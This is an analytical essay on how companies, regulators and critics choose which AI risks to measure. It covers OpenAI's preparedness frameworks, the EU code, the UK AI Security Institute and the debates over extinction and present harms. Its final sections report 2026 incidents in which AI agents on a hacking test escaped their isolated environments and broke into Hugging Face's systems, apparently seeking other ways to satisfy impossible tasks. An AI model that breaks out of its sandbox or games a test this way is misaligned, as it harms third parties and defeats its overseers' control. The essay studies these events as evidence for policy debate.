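The drafters decide much of what companies will measure when they choose which risks are compulsory. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the compulsory risks, but the March 2025 draft made it optional. Fortune (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament were also concerned that a draft had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

Both sides can find support in the AI Act. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, so a developer can argue that discrimination doesn't qualify. Employers were using biased hiring software long before chatbots, and a more capable model may well understand the claimant with limited English better than a weaker one does.

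But the same definition also mentions a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights. An applicant whom one hiring program underrates can try employers that use other programs, but if every employer uses the same model, she may get the same rejection everywhere. No earlier hiring program had that effect, so discrimination on this scale could plausibly count as a new risk that comes with a few very capable models. This seems to me a closer call than the code's two lists suggest.

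### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and took it up again

Companies also choose which risks to measure. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks, rating hacking, weapons, model autonomy, and persuasion from low to critical. Fortune notes that OpenAI said at the time it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. A high enough rating on persuasion could therefore have blocked a release.

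In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). To become a tracked category, a risk must now meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, new (people couldn't have caused it with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself met the criteria, but persuasion didn't.

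Hackenburg and colleagues have since measured persuasion in thousands of conversations, so measurement was probably not the obstacle. Severity is a much bigger obstacle, because OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California law but fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says that a high threshold gives the worst risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

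Thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its obligations in California and the EU. This framework covers persuasion again, now under the name "harmful manipulation", with examples such as influence operations and election interference. The table compares it with the earlier framework and with the laws.

| Risk | Three US state laws | EU code | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
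|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered | Must assess | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Must assess | Research only | Covered, threat models unfinished |
| Hacking | Covered if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Must assess | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Loss of control | Covered | Must assess | Partly tracked, as self-improvement | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
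| Manipulation | Not a listed route | Must assess | Removed | Covered, no tiers |
| Discrimination | Not a listed route | Must consider | Studied elsewhere | Not a category |

California's definition doesn't cover influence campaigns, so the EU code is the more likely reason that manipulation came back. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it, so no pre-release result would require the company to withhold a model.

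OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand. This has some merit, because a single message from an influence campaign can look like anyone's political opinion, and the campaign may become visible only when hundreds of accounts post similar messages. But monitoring starts after people have begun to read the messages, and it can't cover a stolen model.

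In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, which also covers weapons, hacking, AI research and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's thresholds include help with chemical and biological weapons and a doubling of the pace of its research.

OpenAI's list may change again. When it published the May document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that it was rewriting that framework after concluding that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

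### Tests that can't stop a release

Results on the risks that a company tracks can lead to expensive delays. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run on hold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage, and that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

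Companies test for other harms as well. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that it studies bias and emotional well-being separately. Anthropic has reported tests for child safety and political bias in its system cards, the documents published with its new models. Managers might well delay a release after a terrible result on one of these tests. But the frameworks don't commit companies to a delay at any particular score on these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its word.

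Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, calls such neglected harms "orphan risks". In The Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, he compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that influence which risks remain in companies' own frameworks: whether a risk can be measured, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. He calls the gap between a company's own list of risks and the one regulators give it the "safety differential".

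Maynard's leading example is persuasion at OpenAI. The company dropped the category when it was free to choose, then listed it again when it had to explain how it met legal requirements. Maynard finds a similar pattern more widely. Documents that the law requires describe manipulation fluently, but most of those that companies chose to write leave it out. The documents are public and dated, so anyone can check this.

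The evidence on motives is weaker, since a company that leaves out a risk because it is hard to measure may publish the same list as one that leaves it out to save money. The case also shows that a regulator can get a risk back into a document without getting anyone to test for it before release. Maynard started from a draft he had produced with Fable 5, a product of Anthropic, one of the four companies, and then spent three days rewriting it himself.

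He would fix this by defining risk as a threat to something people value. The benefits office could then count a claimant's dignity or her trust in the office, as well as her money. But the list of risks would be extremely long, and someone would still have to decide which could stop a release.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Governments make similar choices when they decide what a testing institute is for. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also got a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children.

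The government chose to focus on harms that people inflict on purpose rather than harms that come from careless use. This covered present harms as well as future catastrophes, since people were already using AI for fraud and abuse. The scope includes an attack on the hospital but mostly excludes a chatbot that misunderstands claimants. The boundary has been somewhat flexible in practice, because *RealityTest*, which AISI published in 2026, began with ordinary people's experiences of customer service.

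Even before this, some people thought the institute's focus was too narrow. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that "safety" had always had a broad meaning and that the UK was trying to restrict it to technical problems with future systems. The US approach at the time included young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. She thought addressing each of these had some support in both parties.

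### The case for a narrow mandate

Albergotti, a technology journalist, takes the opposite view. He argues that no agency has the staff to deal with every effect of AI, and that people who try to prevent a nuclear disaster probably shouldn't also decide how diverse an image generator's pictures are. If they do, a political fight over the pictures could reduce support for their work on weapons. In the same article, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' lending fair are different problems and should have separate names.

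A narrow law also has practical advantages. A regulator can find out fairly easily how much computing power a developer used and whether its revenue exceeds $500 million. The developer knows which risks to report, and inspectors can learn one subject well. If the law also covered bad advice, unfair hiring and lost privacy, the one alarming result about a pathogen might be hard to find in a company's thousand-page report.

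But a mandate to measure catastrophic risk can be hard to enforce. The central term in the three state laws is a "foreseeable and material risk" of something that has never happened, and competent experts can disagree widely about how likely it is. Anyone with the hiring records can recalculate New York City's impact ratio in a few minutes, but an employer can avoid the audit by concluding that a person, not the software, makes the decisions. How enforceable a rule is depends mostly on whether it specifies who has to measure what, and legislators can do that for discrimination as well as for weapons.

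Albergotti compares AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, and points out that nobody expects it to prevent workplace discrimination too. A separate federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, enforces the laws against that. The comparison supports dividing the work between specialists, but this protects people from both kinds of harm only if someone is responsible for each.

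It is hard to say who would have to measure the harm done by the benefits chatbot. The frontier laws apply to the company that trained the model, but they don't cover this kind of harm. The EU's high-risk rules don't take effect until December 2027, and probably won't cover a system that only gives advice. A claimant may be able to sue for discrimination afterwards if she can show that people with limited English get worse answers. She would need the error rate for her group, which nobody has to measure.

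## Is the remaining disagreement about facts, values or resources?

If somebody paid for the study, an evaluator could measure the error rate for claimants with limited English in a few weeks. But a funder with a fixed budget would have to choose that study over another round of hacking tests. People who disagree about that choice may differ on how likely a catastrophe is, which harms matter most, or what the money would achieve, and better measurement helps with only some of these disagreements.

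### When does a catastrophe outrank a common harm?

Suppose chatbots like the benefits office's reach 10 million people in a year, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is 10,000,000 × 0.001, or 10,000 units. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cause 1 billion units of harm. Its expected harm is higher only if its yearly probability is above 10,000 / 1,000,000,000, which is 1 in 100,000.

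| Yearly probability of the catastrophe | Expected cost in units | Compared with the common harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times as large |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | One-hundredth as large |

Measuring the common harm more carefully hardly affects the ranking. If the true rate turned out to be 2 in 1,000, the break-even probability would only double, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, while people's estimates of catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of two. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 50 times the original break-even probability. Someone who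 doubts that anyone will build an uncontrollable system could reasonably give a figure far below break-even.

### What a capability test leaves out

A capability test supplies only one part of the probability of a catastrophe. If a test proves that a model can help with a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen, an evaluator still needs three other probabilities to estimate the yearly risk: that someone with access tries, that they complete the steps the model can't help with, and that public health measures fail to contain the outbreak.

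One expert might put these at 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, which multiply to 1 in 2,000. Another might put them at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, which multiply to 1 in 200 million. The two agree completely about the test, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, and the break-even point lies between those estimates.

More research could narrow some of these gaps. Uplift trials show how far beginners get with the practical work, and emergency exercises show how well hospitals cope. But would-be attackers are rare and secretive, so nobody has a good count of them. For an AI takeover, researchers don't even agree on which steps' probabilities to multiply.

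### Should governments use the estimates anyway?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities, which people in the field call "p(doom)". They made the case in 2024 and reposted it in 2026 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable record. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these gives much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

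A good theory can sometimes make up for a missing record of past events. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because asteroids obey known physical laws, but there is no such theory of how AI will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that expressing a judgment as a number does not give it authority.

They also object on political grounds. If a government bans the release of models that anyone can download, it burdens the people who would have used them, and it owes those people an explanation they could accept, which a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide. They don't object to forecasting as research, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI.

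This is a strong argument against treating 10% like an insurer's figure, but a weaker one for doing nothing, because a government that ignores the risk is also relying on a guess that the probability is too low to matter. *Big bang, low bar* defends taking the risk seriously against a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". As the paper's title suggests, an unlikely disaster can still deserve investigation if it would be large enough. Banning things requires a stronger case. Narayanan and Kapoor say that justification matters most when a policy is burdensome, so they could consistently accept light precautions, such as requiring companies to report incidents, on much less evidence than a ban.

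### Are expected totals the right standard?

People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether to rank harms by multiplying the probability of each loss by its size and adding the results. This calculation treats a unit of loss as equally bad no matter who suffers it or whether anyone can repair it.

A safety researcher might say that 1 billion units is far too low for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover and no future generations would live. If she counts extinction as a loss of 1 trillion units, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 100 million. An ethics researcher might keep the figure of 1 billion but count a poor claimant's loss five times as heavily as a rich person's, which raises the break-even probability to 1 in 20,000. They could not find out which weight is correct by studying chatbots or pathogens.

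Some moral claims can't be expressed as weights. If claimants have a right to equal treatment, the office can't excuse discrimination by showing that it spent the money on preventing a larger expected loss. If the office wrongly took a year of benefits from a woman, it owes her the money whatever the chance of a pandemic next year. Roytburg and Miller call this worry "deferred justice", in which equity has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future risks.

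Both sides have reason to care about rights, though, since a catastrophe would violate many of them. A reader of Transformer, a newsletter about AI, objected to an op-ed's advice to center "the most impacted" because extinction would affect everyone as much as possible. That is true of extinction, but smaller catastrophes would affect some people more than others. A pandemic, for example, would probably kill a larger share of people in countries with few hospitals. Somebody also has to pay for precautions, even if the disaster never comes.

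Not all the critics reject expected totals. Narayanan and Kapoor think these totals are a good way to show how badly governments have prepared for pandemics. They object to extending the method to human extinction caused by AI and to longtermism, the view that people should give great moral weight to the far future.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In May 2023 hundreds of experts, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement about the "risk of extinction" from AI. VentureBeat's *AI experts challenge ‘doomer’ narrative, including ‘extinction risk’ claims* reported that Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, compared the constant talk of existential risk to a cyberattack that floods a server with traffic until ordinary users can't get through. She meant that attention is limited. As Roytburg and Miller summarize it, the full distraction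 argument is that existential risk also draws away money and talent, and that the people who lose out are disproportionately from marginalized groups.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which covered either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

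The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses. The strongest sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points. Its reported p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

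*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary from the safety side, takes this to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a 10, whereas money a funder spends on one can't be spent on the other. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concludes more carefully that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

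There is much less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction fed hype and investment, which then drew attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry. It also questions whether more hype would necessarily mean less work on present harms. The UK said that its AI Security Institute would not work on bias, which shows that an institution can exclude one subject while concentrating on another, but not that bias research elsewhere lost money. To find out, someone could track the budgets of funders that took up catastrophic risk and compare them with those of similar funders that didn't.

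Even proof that the two compete for money wouldn't settle how to divide it. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, which makes its expected harm 100 times the common harm. If £1 million would halve the common harm, it would prevent 5,000 units of harm. If the same sum would reduce the current risk of catastrophe by a thousandth, it would prevent 1,000 units. The money would then do more good at the benefits office, even though the catastrophe is the bigger problem. If it could reduce the risk by a hundredth instead, it would prevent 10,000 units and do more good there than at the benefits office. Evaluators can often estimate the reduction in harm at the benefits office by trying the improvement, but a small reduction in the chance of something that has never happened is very hard to observe.

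### Are ethics recommendations too broad to act on?

Engineers complain that ethics papers often call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without specifying what to change in a model, so a team that agrees with a paper may still not know how to act on it. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

The complaint is fair about some papers, but it isn't a reason to prefer safety work in general. "Make the chatbot just" and "make the model aligned with human values" are both vague, and each needs a definition that someone can apply. For example, claimants with limited English now get wrong answers 21 times as often as fluent writers, and the office could require that they get them no more than twice as often.

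Engineers may also find a recommendation impractical because it isn't addressed to them. "Keep the telephone line open" is specific, and a manager could do it without changing the model. The scoping argument is strongest where an ethics researcher wants to change something no single organization controls, such as poverty or a country's treatment of migrants. Better measurement could show how much these contribute to the harm, but the office still couldn't fix them.

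### Small harms that add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has worked on both AI ethics and existential risk, thinks the usual division between the two fields leaves out a way present harms could lead to catastrophe. In the familiar story, which she calls decisive risk, one extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with accumulative risk, where many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

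Her example is set in 2040. Years of convincing fakes have left people unable to agree on what is true. Governments watch their citizens closely, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals routinely hack household devices. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official announcements, and governments with crises at home fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system could have caused all this.

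*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that existing systems could worsen other existential dangers without any superintelligent AI. If either account is right, studies of manipulation and lost trust would also provide information about catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports the claim that shocks spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage is permanent, since most economies recovered. Another objection is that the theory is too complicated to use. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that monitoring could focus on thresholds and early warnings, but she acknowledges that researchers don't yet know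 which signals would show that a threshold was near.

Researchers could test parts of such a chain by checking whether claimants who get bad advice from the chatbot trust the office less, and whether people who distrust public offices are more likely to ignore a flood warning. Unlike separate tests of accuracy and manipulation, these studies could show whether two harms reinforce each other, though they wouldn't show that civilization is close to collapse.

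Accumulative risk gives safety researchers a reason to care about the harms that ethics researchers study, but it isn't the same reason ethics researchers have. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk could become existential, and a safety researcher might ignore the ones that can't. An ethics researcher would say that the claimant's lost year of benefits matters even if it never contributes to anything larger.

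### The case for a broader safety movement

Narayanan and Kapoor want what they call a "big tent" safety movement that doesn't put superintelligence and extinction at the center. In a 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they say that warnings of extinction are sincere rather than a marketing trick, but also mistaken and bad for safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor start by conceding that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. Most recommendations that expert panels had made since 2009 went unused. Cybersecurity may be worse, because its specialists rarely study failures that could spread across the whole internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies such weaknesses, and they don't think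 making models better behaved is the main remedy. On that view, an evaluator worried about the hospital would also want to measure how quickly it could restore its patient records after an attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that extinction warnings crowd out better-grounded ones. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Narayanan and Kapoor say his resignation got orders of magnitude more attention than reports that summer of AI agents breaking into real organizations' systems. But the resignation also seems to have drawn attention to the break-ins. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), for example, began with Coxon and then described them in detail. The resignation did not obviously help anyone at a benefits office.

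Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, gives a practical reason for breadth. Societies may never agree on the probability of extinction, she writes, but they can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. She proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, and independent bodies to audit models and repeat companies' tests. Some people in the safety community are interested in breadth too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement has long excluded the public by design.

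Others think a broad movement would lose its purpose. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 forum post, imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which would make people start to doubt the warning. The post is mainly about unrelated politics, but in the comments its author also separates the risk of extinction from "mundane harms" such as deepfakes. The analogy is persuasive to someone who already accepts that the risk from AI is that high. Narayanan and Kapoor don't, so they want a movement that doesn't depend on it.

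Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, gives a more technical reason to keep the focus narrow. In an interview for DT Next's *Loss of control*, he said that nobody yet knows how to make AI care about humanity, and that solving this will take time. Although he wasn't replying to the big-tent essay, his view implies that better defenses against pandemics and hackers would help against human attackers but might fail against a system that outthinks the people who built those defenses.

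Part of this dispute is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes this. Researchers can measure how quickly hospitals and public offices adopt AI, so evidence could narrow that disagreement. The two camps already agree on some policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself.

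### What people made of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed break-ins by their own agents. These incidents looked like evidence that might change minds.

Many safety researchers thought this was what they had been warning about. Soares stressed that no human had told the agents to do it, and called it "GPT's first felony". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She presented this as her impression of how serious it was, not as a calculated probability.

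Critics mostly accepted the facts but disputed how they were described. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures other important issues. The security experts Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight rather than panic. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor found Dario Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying. These critics are mainly computer scientists, security specialists and writers on technology policy, so their views are only a rough guide to what AI ethics researchers think.

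Experiments could help settle some of this disagreement. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. Evaluators could give agents a mix of possible and impossible tasks, with and without an explicit ban on leaving the test environment, and count how often they leave. This would not give the probability of a takeover, but if agents left only when the task was impossible and leaving was not banned, the test's design would explain much of what happened. If they left under every condition, the problem would lie more with the models.

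The incidents did change how safety evaluators work. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate what its agents had done, and later announced a system for disclosing such incidents. By mid-November it also had what Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Studying agents inside the company that runs them is closer to how ethics researchers study a workplace. But the evaluators are still looking for loss of control, and there is little sign that they have begun measuring harms like the claimant's.

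Critics also show little sign of wanting capability thresholds that they didn't want before. Narayanan was already teaching students about catastrophic internet failures five years ago. The clearest changes of mind were among journalists. The columnist who interviewed Soares thought the subject premature when they met in May, but wrote about it after the break-ins. In the left-wing magazine The Nation, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* told readers to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively", which is a demand for action more than for a different kind of test.
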